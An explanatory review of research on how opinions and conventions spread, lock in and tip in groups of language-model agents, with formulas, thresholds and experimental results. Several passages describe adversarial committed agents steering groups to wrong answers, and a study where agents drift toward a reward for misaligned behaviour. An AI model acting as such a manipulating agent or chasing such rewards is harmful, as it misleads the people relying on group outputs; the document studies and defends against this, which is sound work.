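Many real systems mix a strong model with cheaper ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* tests whose label wins in such a group. In the main experiment, each group had eight agents of a large, eight of a medium and eight of a small model from the same family. Every model had its own meaningless label, which filled its agents' memories at the start. The researchers ran 108 trials in each of seven families: two from GPT (4.1 and 5), two from Qwen (2.5 and 3.5), and one each from Claude, Gemma and Gemini. (For Gemini, the three models were successive generations.)

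In every family, groups settled most often on the large model's label, then the medium model's, then the small model's. In typical trials, all the agents, including the large model's, first moved towards the middle as their memories filled with a mixture of labels. Then the whole group moved to one label.

The researchers also tested groups with twelve agents of a larger model and twelve of a smaller one from the same family, using four families. The larger model's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, fairly close to an even split.

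The proposed explanation is that larger models respond more consistently to their memories. Suppose one of two labels fills a share s of an agent's memory. The agent says that label with probability

s + w s(1 − s)(2s − 1),

where w is the model's *assertion strength*. At w = 0, an agent whose memory is 60% A says A 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma model, with w = 2.52, would say it 72% of the time, and the largest, with w = 3.44, 77%.

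Assertion strength resembles conformity strength, and the agents that follow majorities most closely are also the most influential. This is because each agent follows the majority in its own memory, which starts out full of its own model's label. An agent that follows it closely keeps repeating that label while less consistent agents are already saying others. Longer memories therefore helped the large Gemma model, whose share of wins in groups of 24 rose from 42% with six remembered labels to 78% with forty.

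For the whole group, the researchers assume that the share x_k of label k changes at the rate

x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²),

where w_k is the assertion strength of the model that started with label k. From equal shares, the label with the largest w grows fastest. In the three families whose weights are public, w increased with model size and matched the order of wins. However, the researchers estimated w from the same trials whose outcomes it was meant to explain, and in the commercial families their method could not separate the large models from the medium ones.

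The equation also fits poorly in the 7–9% of trials that the small model won. Once a label spreads, agents of the other models say it too, with their own assertion strengths. A version that allows for this fits those trials better but no longer predicts which label will win. The experiments therefore support the claim that larger models have more influence better than they support this explanation for it.

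### Ending up outside the range of opinions

Language models that discuss a question can become more or less confident in an answer than any of them was at the start. This can't happen if agents only average their numbers. Three agents that give a diagnosis probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, and keep averaging their own number with the others', will always stay between 50% and 70%. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of 42 diseases. Each agent first answered alone, then went through five rounds in which it saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. In 77% of thirty Llama 3.1 discussions, some agent's confidence in the correct disease went more than ten percentage points above or below the starting range. The figure was 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

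To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a *hidden anchor*, an opinion that keeps pulling on it whatever its neighbour says:

new opinion = old opinion + a × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + g × (anchor − old opinion).

Suppose all three agents start at 60% and have an anchor at 95%. Because they agree, the middle term is zero. With g = 0.34, roughly the average in the fitted models, the agents move to 72% in the next round and 80% in the one after. The anchor acts like a bias h, but it may not show in the agents' first answers.

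A model with this many adjustable numbers will fit almost any discussion, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted it to two discussions of each case and used it to predict a third. For Llama, the model with anchors explained 44% of the variation in the agents' step-by-step changes, compared with about 5% for models without them. Adding anchors did not improve the predictions for Qwen on average, and made them much worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu call the result close to a single-model phenomenon.

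The movement did not make Llama more accurate either. Its groups ended on the correct disease in 43% of discussions, against 57% for each of the other two models. The experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, so some of the movement might have happened without discussion.

### Reaching an outcome and staying there

Even if groups like the fifty agents from the file-format example always settle on A when they start a project with no files, a group already using B would not necessarily move to A. Under the simple rule that an agent picks A when m + h + e is greater than zero, even a tiny bias towards A is enough to settle the group on A at m = 0, but the same bias changes nothing at m = −1, when everyone is on B.

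Flint Ashery and colleagues tested both situations with live models. All forty Llama 3 groups that started with empty memories settled on M. When the researchers instead filled every agent's memory with Q, groups of Llama 3, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed on Q, but Llama 3.1 groups switched to M at once. The researchers ran only three to ten groups per model in this second test, but the difference was clear.

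The stability calculations in the 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* show the same contrast on a larger scale. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, consensus on either word was stable in all eleven word pairs. A thousand GPT-4o agents starting with empty memories would almost certainly settle on "African", but if they already agreed on "White", they would return to it after a small disturbance. For Llama, consensus on either word was stable in only two pairs. One of these was "short" and "tall", the pair for which two agents were enough to make the outcome certain.

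## How strong must a constant outside push be to break an agreement?

The
 strength of the push needed to break an agreement depends on how the agents respond to one another. Suppose all fifty agents write format B while every prompt recommends A. If the agents average their opinions, any constant push toward A, however weak, eventually moves the group to A. If they follow the majority sharply, the group stays with B as long as the push is below a critical size.

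### Agents that average their opinions

Instead of a choice between A and B, give each agent an opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the probability that A is the better format. In each round, every agent moves some way towards the opinions it sees. If all agents have equal influence, this brings them together without moving the group's mean. Now let the standing instruction raise the mean by a small amount b per round. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gives the result:

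mean after T rounds = starting mean + T × b, up to a maximum of 1.

A group that agrees on 0.10 reaches 1 after 90 rounds if the drift per round, b, is 0.01, and after 900 rounds if b is 0.001. The size of the drift determines only how long the move takes. An agreement on 0.11 is as stable as an agreement on 0.10, so nothing brings the group back after a small step. Such drift occurred in simulations built from measured responses, where groups of four of Dhayalkar's eight small models came to believe false claims.

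A steady pull towards one position keeps moving agents that already agree, much as a hidden anchor does. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents argue about twelve topics for five rounds, using six models. Their equation for each change of opinion includes a pull towards the partner and a pull towards the model's default stance, both proportional to distance. A pair that agrees would end up at the default stance whether the second pull closed 2% or 10% of the remaining distance to it per round. That distance would halve about every 34 rounds at 2% and about every seven at 10%.

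In the actual dialogues, opinions mostly settled near a position that depended on the topic after a round or two. But both pulls weakened as the discussion went on, and a push that fades quickly enough moves a group only a limited distance.

Agents that hold on to their first opinion resist better. Pokharel and Dantu give the standard formula for this, which in simplified form is

new opinion = λ × (opinion after averaging) + (1 − λ) × (first opinion).

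If a push adds b in every round, the group's mean settles b / (1 − λ) from where it started. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0.01, a group that began at 0.10 stops at 0.20 instead of going to 1. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same contrast in groups of four language models. A small one-sided distortion in the agents' messages built up into a confidently wrong consensus when the agents simply averaged, but had little effect when the same models stayed anchored to their first opinions.

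### Agents that follow the majority

A file format has no halfway position. An agent that chooses between A and B can only change its probability of picking each one, and the other agents see only the pick. With the bias h and the push e included, the response curve becomes

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h + e)]}.

To see where a group settles, count A as +1 and B as −1. An agent that revises then makes an average choice of P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh[β(m + h + e)]. It replaces the choice of a randomly picked agent, which was m on average. So each revision moves the collective opinion towards the tanh value, by 1/N of the gap in a group of N agents. The movement stops, on average, when

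m = tanh[β(m + h + e)].

The right-hand side, plotted against m, is an S-shaped curve, and the left-hand side is a straight diagonal line. The steady states are the points where they cross. The slope of the curve is never more than β, so if β is below 1, the curve crosses the diagonal only once and the group's history makes no lasting difference. If β is above 1 and the bias and push are small, there are three crossings. The outer two are stable, one with most agents on A and the other with most on B. The middle one is unstable and separates their basins of attraction.

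A push towards A slides the curve sideways. The stable state near B and the unstable state in the middle move closer together, meet and disappear. At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is exactly 1:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β) for a group on B.

Inserting this value into the steady-state equation gives the critical value of h + e:

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

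where artanh is the inverse of tanh. While h + e is smaller than this in either direction, both agreements are stable. Once it is larger, only the agreement on the favoured option remains.

A push of 0.1 has the same effect on an agent as a shift of 0.1 in the majority it sees, or five agents in every hundred switching from B to A. The critical values come out as follows:

| Conformity strength β | Critical value of h + e | Same as this share of agents switching |
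|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | no lock-in | – |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 38% |

As β grows, the critical value approaches 1, its value in the best-response case, where the push must be strong enough for an agent to pick A while everyone else uses B. The mild instruction in the file-format example, a push of 0.2, is too weak to break the agreement on B when agents best-respond. With the smoother curve, it breaks the agreement if β is below about 1.7.

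A model's own bias lowers or raises the outside push needed to break an agreement. If β is 2 and the model leans towards A by 0.2, a push of 0.07 towards A is enough to move a group away from B. If the model leans towards B by 0.2, the push has to be 0.47.

### Little warning before the jump

The agreement gives way all at once. For a large group with β = 2 and no bias, the steady-state equation gives these shares of agents on A when the group starts on B:

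| Push towards A | Share of agents on A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.26 | 12% |
| 0.27 | 99% |

Doubling the push toward A from 0.1 to 0.2 makes only three more agents in a hundred use A, but raising it to 0.3 moves almost everyone. An operator who stopped at 0.2 could reasonably conclude that instructions don't work. Once the group has switched to A, bringing it back takes an opposite push of 0.27.

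Just above the critical value, the group stays near its old state for a long time because the curve still passes very close to the diagonal. With a push of 0.27, each agent has to revise about forty times before A has a majority, compared with about four times for a push of 0.4. A test that stops after ten revisions per agent would wrongly record the push of 0.27 as too weak to break the agreement.

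Testing an instruction on one agent with an evenly divided list of peers is also misleading. At β = 2, a push of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 60% when the peers are evenly split, but only from 2% to 3% when they agree on B as firmly as they can.

The calculation assumes a very large group. In a group of fifty, a chance run of errors can break the agreement even when the push is below the critical value.

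In Yang's experiments, language models roughly averaged when they exchanged numbers, but followed the majority when they picked one of two letters. So a weak, constant push may shift agents' views a long way over time if the system has them share percentages, but may have no lasting effect if they share only a yes or a no.

### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

To find out how often real models can get stuck, De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of nine language models on a hundred pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", and six were trivial, such as "coffee" and "tea". The researchers varied how many other agents supported each side, and fitted β and h for each model and pair. They applied no outside push, so e was zero. Nearly all the curves had the tanh shape, and when the researchers stretched and shifted each one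 according to its β and h, these curves fell on a single curve.

A group can stay in agreement against the model's own leaning when β is above 1 and h is smaller than the critical value. The fitted values met both conditions for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking switched off, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting.

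Groups of fifty Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, every group moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups ended on each option. When 90% started there, virtually all groups stayed. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always ended on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always moved towards gender self-identification, so lock-in depends on the model as well as the question.

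The researchers then tested the critical value more widely by picking twenty random pairs for each model and running ten groups per pair, with 95% of the agents starting on the option the model disfavours. Groups stayed on that option when the fitted h was below the critical value and returned to the favoured one when it was above.

This is a real prediction of group behaviour from the answers of single agents, but the experiments made it an easy one. The agents had no memory and saw only the others' current opinions, so the response curve determined almost everything that happened, and a well-fitted curve ought to predict the outcome. An agent that remembers its reasons for choosing A, or that can check whether A works, would need a different curve. The experiments also had only two options, and every agent saw every other. More reasoning might weaken conformity or strengthen it, and these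 experiments do not show which.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group *misaligned* when it agrees on the option it would not have chosen from an even start. They write that such a group would deviate from human values, but the measure only compares the group's choice with the model's own preference, so a Gemma group that prefers pizza and gets stuck on pasta counts as misaligned. Lock-in is also most common where it matters least, because groups get stuck most easily when h is close to zero and the model has almost no preference. Lock-in is more worrying for pairs where the model has a strong preference, but fewer of those pairs fall in the region where it is possible. The percentages also depend on which hundred pairs the researchers chose.

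The curve kept its shape under several changes to the experiment, though the fitted values changed. Across five ways of introducing the list, such as describing it as a survey or a discussion, β and h varied enough that some pairs crossed the critical line. In three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly with group size, while h tended to shrink. In the earlier experiments with meaningless letters, β fell with group size in most models. If the newer result holds, larger groups are somewhat easier to lock in.

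### How much of the curve is conformity?

Other experiments support a response that rises with the number of peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, averaged over 23 models, agents switched to a wrong answer more often with each increase in the number of peers who gave it. One peer with the correct answer reduced the switching by 7.5 percentage points on one set of questions and 16 on another. The reduction came from what the dissenter said, and breaking the unanimity did little by itself. The tanh formula cannot represent this effect because it includes the number of peers but not the content of what they say.

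As in Yang's test with impersonal numbers, some of the measured effect may not be social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) points out that models also change their choices when the prompt changes in ways unrelated to other agents, such as the order of the options. A list with forty-nine mentions of B might attract an agent to B even if the prompt attributed them to nobody. This makes little difference to lock-in, because the list is there in every round either way. It matters for the remedy, because telling agents to think independently of their colleagues may not help if the repetition itself moves them.

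Some models hardly respond to their neighbours. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed three small models on a square grid where each agent saw four neighbours and answered yes or no. Of these, Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours. At the lowest temperature, its β was about 1.4 and its bias about 2.0 in the units used here, while the critical bias for that β is only 0.11. By the fitted formula, an agent whose four neighbours all gave the opposite answer would still give its preferred answer 94% of the time, so such a group cannot stay locked in against its own preference.

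De Nobili's prompt asked each agent which state it would like to have, and language models often favour "yes" over "no". In preliminary tests, other prompts greatly changed the balance between bias and conformity. But in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B also had relatively few pairs that allowed lock-in, so its result on the grid fits the wider pattern.

### Pushing on the output directly

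De Marzo and colleagues tested outside influence only by adding committed agents. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) is the closest direct test of a constant push. A language model scores every candidate for its next token (a word or part of a word) before picking one. Many commercial interfaces let the user add a fixed number to the score of a chosen token. Okawa used this setting to favour one answer by the same amount for every agent in every round, regardless of what the others had said.

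Groups of eleven agents first answered on their own, then saw one another's answers and revised, all at the same time. One task was a choice between the letters O and I. The other described a workplace and asked whether Jane or John should do a certain task. Okawa varied both the added score, b, and the sampling temperature, T, which controls how random the model's picks are. The fitted rule was

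next m = tanh[(J m + w b + h₀) / T] + random noise,

where J is the strength of influence between agents, w is the model's sensitivity to the added score, and h₀ is its existing leaning. This has the same form as the earlier formula, with β equal to J/T and the push e equal to wb/J.

At low temperatures, groups given even a weak added score agreed almost completely on the favoured answer, often within a few rounds. At high temperatures, they agreed much less. At T = 1.2, the fitted curves followed the final results over the whole range of added scores, and most predictions fell within the experimental uncertainty. So the tanh rule works with an adjustable push, at least when each model has its own fitted weight w.

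But the experiment doesn't show how strong a push must be to break an agreement, because the agents had no agreement at the start. They gave their first answers under the same push, so they already leaned in its direction when they began to influence one another, and a push well below the critical value could lead them to agree in that direction.

A low temperature also strengthens the effect of the push on an agent that sees no other agents. Suppose two answers would be equally likely, and the user adds 0.2 to the score of one of them. A lone agent then picks that answer 55% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.1. Part of the agreement at low temperatures may therefore come from many agents responding separately to the same push. This is especially plausible for the GPT models, because Okawa's fits gave them a negative J on the task with Jane and John, meaning that agents tended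 to move away from the majority. Agreement among such agents does not sustain itself.

If β really equals J/T, raising the temperature can also break a lock-in. For a model with J = 2, the critical value would be 0.54 at T = 0.5, 0.27 at T = 1 and 0.09 at T = 1.5. At T = 2, lock-in would no longer be possible. Other measurements fit this rule badly. De Marzo and colleagues found almost the same response curves at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, although the rule says β should fall by four fifths over that range. This is probably because their prompts used new agent names and a new order each time, so much of the variation in the answers came from the prompts. De Nobili found that temperature reduced conformity and bias at different rates, whereas the rule divides both by the same number.

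Okawa also observed groups in more realistic tasks, with no added score. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, saw the others' proposals and revised their own. At temperatures below about 0.5, they quickly converged on portfolios dominated by US companies. Higher temperatures reduced the US share only slightly in absolute terms. In a version where agents remembered only the previous round, groups at a temperature of 1.5 still put about 92% of the money into the United States.

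Incentives can produce the same kind of jump. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a pre-registered test, for which the researchers published their predictions in advance. Agents faced a reward that drew them towards misaligned behaviour and a control incentive that drew them away from it. The theory predicted that misalignment would change smoothly as the researchers adjusted the two, but it never did. The whole population gathered near whichever target had the stronger incentive, and when the two incentives were comparable, the outcome depended on the run's random seed. A group with two stable states would behave like this, although the result doesn't show what incentive would move a population that had already settled.

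### Does an instruction simply add to the other influences?

The critical value applies to a real instruction only if the instruction acts like e in the formula. In terms of odds, the formula is

log[P(A) / P(B)] = 2β(m + h + e).

With β = 2, a push of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the logarithm of the odds of A, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This factor must be the same whether the other agents all use A, all use B or are evenly divided.

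The best evidence that influences on a language model can add in this way comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They made a model answer like a certain kind of person, such as a psychopath, by combining up to 128 example answers in the prompt with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals while it runs. Their formula for the log-odds adds one term for each method. Its predictions for combinations left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers, averaged over five personas.

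Steering is a good analogy for a constant push because it applies the same shift to every prompt. But its effect stopped adding to that of the examples when the steering was very strong, and on some models steering had no clear effect. Additional examples also had less effect as their number grew. If peers' answers work like examples, going from 40 to 49 colleagues on B would matter less than going from 1 to 10. The tests also used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not larger models given an instruction that competes with a list of colleagues' choices.

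An instruction can also change how strongly a model's peers influence it. The introductions that De Marzo and colleagues tried changed β as well as h, and a higher β raises the critical value. Suppose a model leans towards A by 0.2, β is 2, and the group is stuck on B. An instruction that adds a push of 0.1 brings the total to 0.3, above the critical 0.27, and the group moves to A. But suppose the instruction is "We recommend format A, and please keep files consistent across the team", and its second half raises β to 3. The critical value then rises to 0.43, and the group stays on B. An instruction to disregard the other agents' formats could move the group to A without adding any push, if it brought β below 1.

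Researchers can check this with single agents before running a group. They can show an agent lists with different majorities, with and without the instruction, and plot the log-odds of A against m. If the instruction only adds a push, the two lines are parallel, and the horizontal distance between them is e. If one line is steeper, the instruction has changed β, and the critical value must be recalculated. The lists should include nearly unanimous ones, because agents in a locked-in group see lists like these.

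## How many unmoving agents can turn a population, and does it turn back?

About ten committed agents can turn fifty ordinary ones if the ordinary agents have a conformity strength of 2 and no bias of their own. The fifty then keep their new behaviour after the ten leave. Both results depend heavily on the model and the question. In experiments with language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement ranged from zero to two thirds, and some groups reverted after the committed agents left.

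### A push that weakens as it works

Unlike a standing instruction, which reaches every agent directly, a committed agent changes only what the others see. In this version of the earlier example, ten programs hard-coded to write A join fifty agents using B, and no instruction recommends either format.

Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be the committed side, +1 for A or −1 for B. The ordinary agents have a collective opinion m, as before. The opinion of all agents together, M, is then

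M = (m + zs) / (1 + z).

So the committed agents shift the majority that everyone sees by

M − m = [z / (1 + z)] × (s − m).

In a population of sixty, ten agents committed to A raise A's margin (the share using A minus the share using B) by 0.33 when the other fifty all use B, by 0.17 when the fifty are evenly split, and by nothing once all fifty use A. An instruction would push equally hard in all three cases.

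The ordinary agents respond to M along the usual S-shaped curve, so they settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. Replacing m with its value in terms of M gives the equation that De Marzo and colleagues use:

M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M).

As with a constant push, the old agreement disappears when the curve on the right only just touches the diagonal, where its slope is 1:

β{1 − tanh²[β(M + h)]} − z = 1.

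For β = 2, h = 0 and a group that starts on B and faces agents committed to A, both equations hold at M ≈ −0.38 and z ≈ 0.19. With fifty ordinary agents, this z corresponds to 9.5 committed agents. Five committed agents would leave about 5% of the ordinary agents on A, while ten would eventually raise that share to about 98%.

The tipping point rises with conformity strength. With no bias, the equations give:

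| Conformity strength β | Tipping point z | Committed agents needed for fifty ordinary ones | Share of all agents at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 5 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 10 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 17 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 24 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 33 | 40% |

Agents that always chose the best response would not switch until half of all agents were committed to the other side. These figures, like those for the constant push, are calculated assuming a very large group.

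A small bias among the ordinary agents can greatly change how many committed agents it takes to turn them. If β is 2 and fifty ordinary agents lean towards A by 0.2, three committed agents are enough to move them from B to A. If they lean towards B by the same amount, it takes twenty.

De Marzo and colleagues report that for some pairs of opinions, fewer than 10% committed agents can tip a group of fifty or more. They describe these pairs as deep inside the region where both agreements are stable. But in their equation, the lowest tipping points are near the edge of that region, where β is only slightly above 1 or the model already leans towards the committed side. They add that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so members who post more often have more influence than their number alone would give them.

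### What remains after they leave

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group returns to its original opinion by adding committed agents to groups of fifty and later removing them. In one test, 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" joined a group that favoured "gender self-identification". The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the 35 left. In another, 225 agents committed to non-renewable energy, or 4.5 for every ordinary agent, joined a group that favoured renewable energy, but the group returned to renewable energy after they left.

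The model's own bias explains the difference. For the first pair, the bias is below the critical value, so either agreement can sustain itself. For the energy pair, the bias is above that value, so only the agreement on renewable energy can sustain itself. Committed agents can hold such a group in the other state while they stay, but the group reverts after they leave, however many there were.

The researchers then varied the number of committed agents in steps, from thirty on one side down to zero, up to thirty on the other side, and back again. Each step began from the state in which the last one ended. On the question about gender, Gemma 3 27B groups kept their current opinion well past the point where the committed agents had changed sides, then switched abruptly. They did the same on the way back, so the two switches came at different values of z. Plotted against z, the two paths form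 a *hysteresis loop*.

In the example with β = 2 and no bias, the loop would run from z = −0.19 to z = +0.19. Inside the loop, two groups with the same model, prompts and committed agents can hold opposite opinions because their histories differ. Bringing the fifty file-format agents back to B would take ten agents committed to B, since removing the ten that had committed to A would not be enough.

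Across all nine models, the observed switching points clustered around those predicted from the β and h of single agents. This match is good evidence for the equation, but at each step of the sweep the researchers allowed only fifty updates, one per agent on average, before measuring. Just past a tipping point, a group can need dozens of updates per agent to switch, so the sweep may have recorded some switches late and made some loops look too wide. Random errors would have the opposite effect and make switches happen earlier. The withdrawal tests are less open to this objection because the energy group had time to return.

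The agents do not remember earlier answers, but the list of current opinions in each prompt preserves the group's opinion. After every agent has revised its answer a few times, no answer from the period with committed agents is left. However, each agent gave its new answer after seeing a list dominated by the new opinion, and that answer then appeared on the next agent's list. The opinion would survive even if an operator replaced all fifty agents one by one with new copies.

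### Ten per cent, a quarter or two thirds

In 2011, Jierui Xie and colleagues studied the naming game with two words and a minority committed to one of them. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the minority overturns the established word once it exceeds about 10% of the population. Such a small minority can win because an ordinary agent can know both words at once. An agent that knows only the established word, B, and hears the minority's word, A, keeps both. If it then hears A again before it hears B, it drops B.

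The figure depends on the exact rule. In the standard game, a successful exchange changes the word lists of both speaker and listener. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) examines a version in which only the listener changes, and finds a threshold of about 7%. This can be worked out by hand. Suppose ordinary agents hear A r times for every time they hear B. In a steady state, the numbers who know only B, both words and only A are then in the ratio 1 : r : r². The share of committed agents that keeps this mixture going is

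p = r(1 − r) / [(1 + r)(2 + r)].

The right-hand side has a maximum of 7.2%, when r is about 0.37. If the committed share is above 7.2%, there is no steady state in which B is ahead, so everyone ends up on A.

Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, generalised the game's rules and found that a threshold for the minority's size still existed. The time to reach agreement grows with the logarithm of the population when the minority is above the threshold, but exponentially when it is below, so a minority that is too small could win in principle but almost never would in a large population.

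Turning a group of people seems to take a larger minority than the simple naming game predicts. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested ten groups whose members earned money for agreeing, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Ye and Zino report that the experiment had 194 participants and that each group first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then introduced a minority, 15% to 35% of the group, that insisted on another name. Minorities of about 25% or more consistently won. This estimate of the tipping point is rough, because there were only ten groups of about twenty people and each faced a minority of one size.

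Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the corresponding test with language models. They filled every agent's memory with one of two letters and had some agents always play the other. In the table, the favoured letter is the one that groups with empty memories usually settled on.

| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
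|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter without any outside influence. Claude's equal figures are consistent with its weak preference between the letters. Llama 2's figure, sixteen of 24, is a majority. With an unbiased tanh curve, half would always be enough, so Llama 2 agents must either lean towards the established letter or respond to their memories in a way the curve does not describe.

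The researchers counted a letter as overturned once 95% of recent interactions matched. For every model except Llama 3, this had to happen within thirty rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Each Llama 3 figure comes from three runs, and each figure for the other models comes from ten.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reports a similar spread in simulations of 10,000 agents, based on four models' recorded responses to eleven word pairs. When every agent could meet every other, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word was 17% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for QwQ-32B. To overturn the less favoured word, it was 10%, 0.2%, 26% and 23%, respectively. These medians exclude cases in which a word collapsed without any committed agents.

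Even within one model, the share of committed agents needed to replace an established word depends on the rival word. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for very large populations choosing between words for emotions. In a population of DeepSeek agents, replacing one established word took more than 63% of agents committed to one rival, but only 21% for a different rival. Some changes needed no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number. For one pair of words in a Llama population, even the smallest committed minority broke the existing agreement, but no committed minority or majority could produce a stable agreement on the other word.

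Flint and colleagues found that the threshold varies from run to run in small groups and may rise or fall as the group grows, before levelling off in large populations. The figures for 24 agents may therefore not hold for much larger groups.

The way agents interact can lower the threshold much further. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulates agents that talk in groups instead of pairs and do not always settle on a shared word after a successful exchange. In one simulation, a single committed individual among 327 (0.3%) overturns the established word.

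The 10% and 25% figures are therefore results for particular rules and groups. Predicting what a new system will do requires measuring how its agents respond to the specific options they face. Percentages from different experiments are also easy to compare wrongly, because they may have different denominators. Ten committed agents added to fifty ordinary ones are 20% of the ordinary agents but about 17% of the whole group.

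With more than two options, a group that abandons its old agreement may not settle on the option the committed agents promoted. Flint and colleagues also withdrew the committed agents partway through the change, with a third word available. The population settled on the third word, which nobody had promoted, in 3–13% of cases.

### Committed members among agents that average

If agents average their opinions instead of choosing between two options, there is no critical number. The standard model is that of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, from 1990. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language models in this form:

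new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' opinions].

Here γ is an agent's attachment to its first opinion, α is its reluctance to change its current one, and the weights measure how much it trusts each other agent. The anchored agents in the previous section follow the same rule, with γ = 1 − λ.

If γ is zero for all the ordinary agents, a single committed agent eventually brings everyone in a connected group to its own opinion. This follows mathematically, because the committed agent's opinion enters the average in every round and nothing pulls the others back. A larger group takes longer but reaches the same opinion. If the committed agent then leaves, the others keep that opinion, since any shared opinion is as stable as any other.

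Even a little attachment to first opinions changes both results. Suppose fifty agents start at 0, with γ = 0.1, α = 0 and equal trust in everyone. One agent committed to 1 moves their opinions to 0.15, five move them to 0.45, and ten move them to 0.60. Each additional committed agent moves the group further, without a sudden jump. After all the committed agents leave, the fifty drift back to 0.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* proves that updating of this kind cannot produce a tipping point. In its experiments with groups of twenty agents, the opinion of the uncommitted agents rose smoothly for all four models as the committed share increased from 5% to 40%. But the language model only wrote and read the messages, while ordinary software stored each agent's opinion as a number and updated it by a fixed rule. The experiments therefore confirm that passing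 opinions through prose does not create a tipping point, though they don't show whether language models average opinions when left to themselves.

Abedini and colleagues tested that more directly. Their agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each answer. One agent's prompt gave it a wrong answer to defend throughout. The researchers then fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the reported probabilities. They used six AI models and two sets of questions, and the fitted model explained an average of 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the AI model and question set. When they fitted it only up to round seven and predicted the last three rounds, it explained 77% to 97%.

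The fit is close, but the prediction was fairly easy to meet. The researchers report that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also have done well. Each group had four to eight members and one committed agent. Because the number of committed agents did not vary, the experiment could not have revealed a tipping point.

This is consistent with the results of De Marzo and colleagues, whose agents each gave a single choice and saw only the choices of others. Agents that exchange probabilities and reasons can move part of the way toward a peer's opinion. Dhayalkar also measured exchanges in which agents built on some models moved away from a peer's opinion, which no averaging rule can reproduce.

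In groups of six where every agent saw all the others, one committed agent turned about a third of the ordinary agents' answers from right to wrong, on questions they all got right without it. Larger groups generally resisted better, as the model predicts when each agent gives equal weight to all the others. Agents also resisted better when their prompts made them more stubborn and persuasive, but strong attachment to first opinions makes it harder for a group to agree on anything.

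Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the weight of unreliable agents instead. The system's owner first gives all agents ten questions with known answers, then attaches a trust score to each agent's messages based on its accuracy. The prompts tell the other agents to follow trusted agents over a simple majority. Depending on the model, between 9% and 49% of answers turned wrong without this defence, and between 2% and 21% with it.

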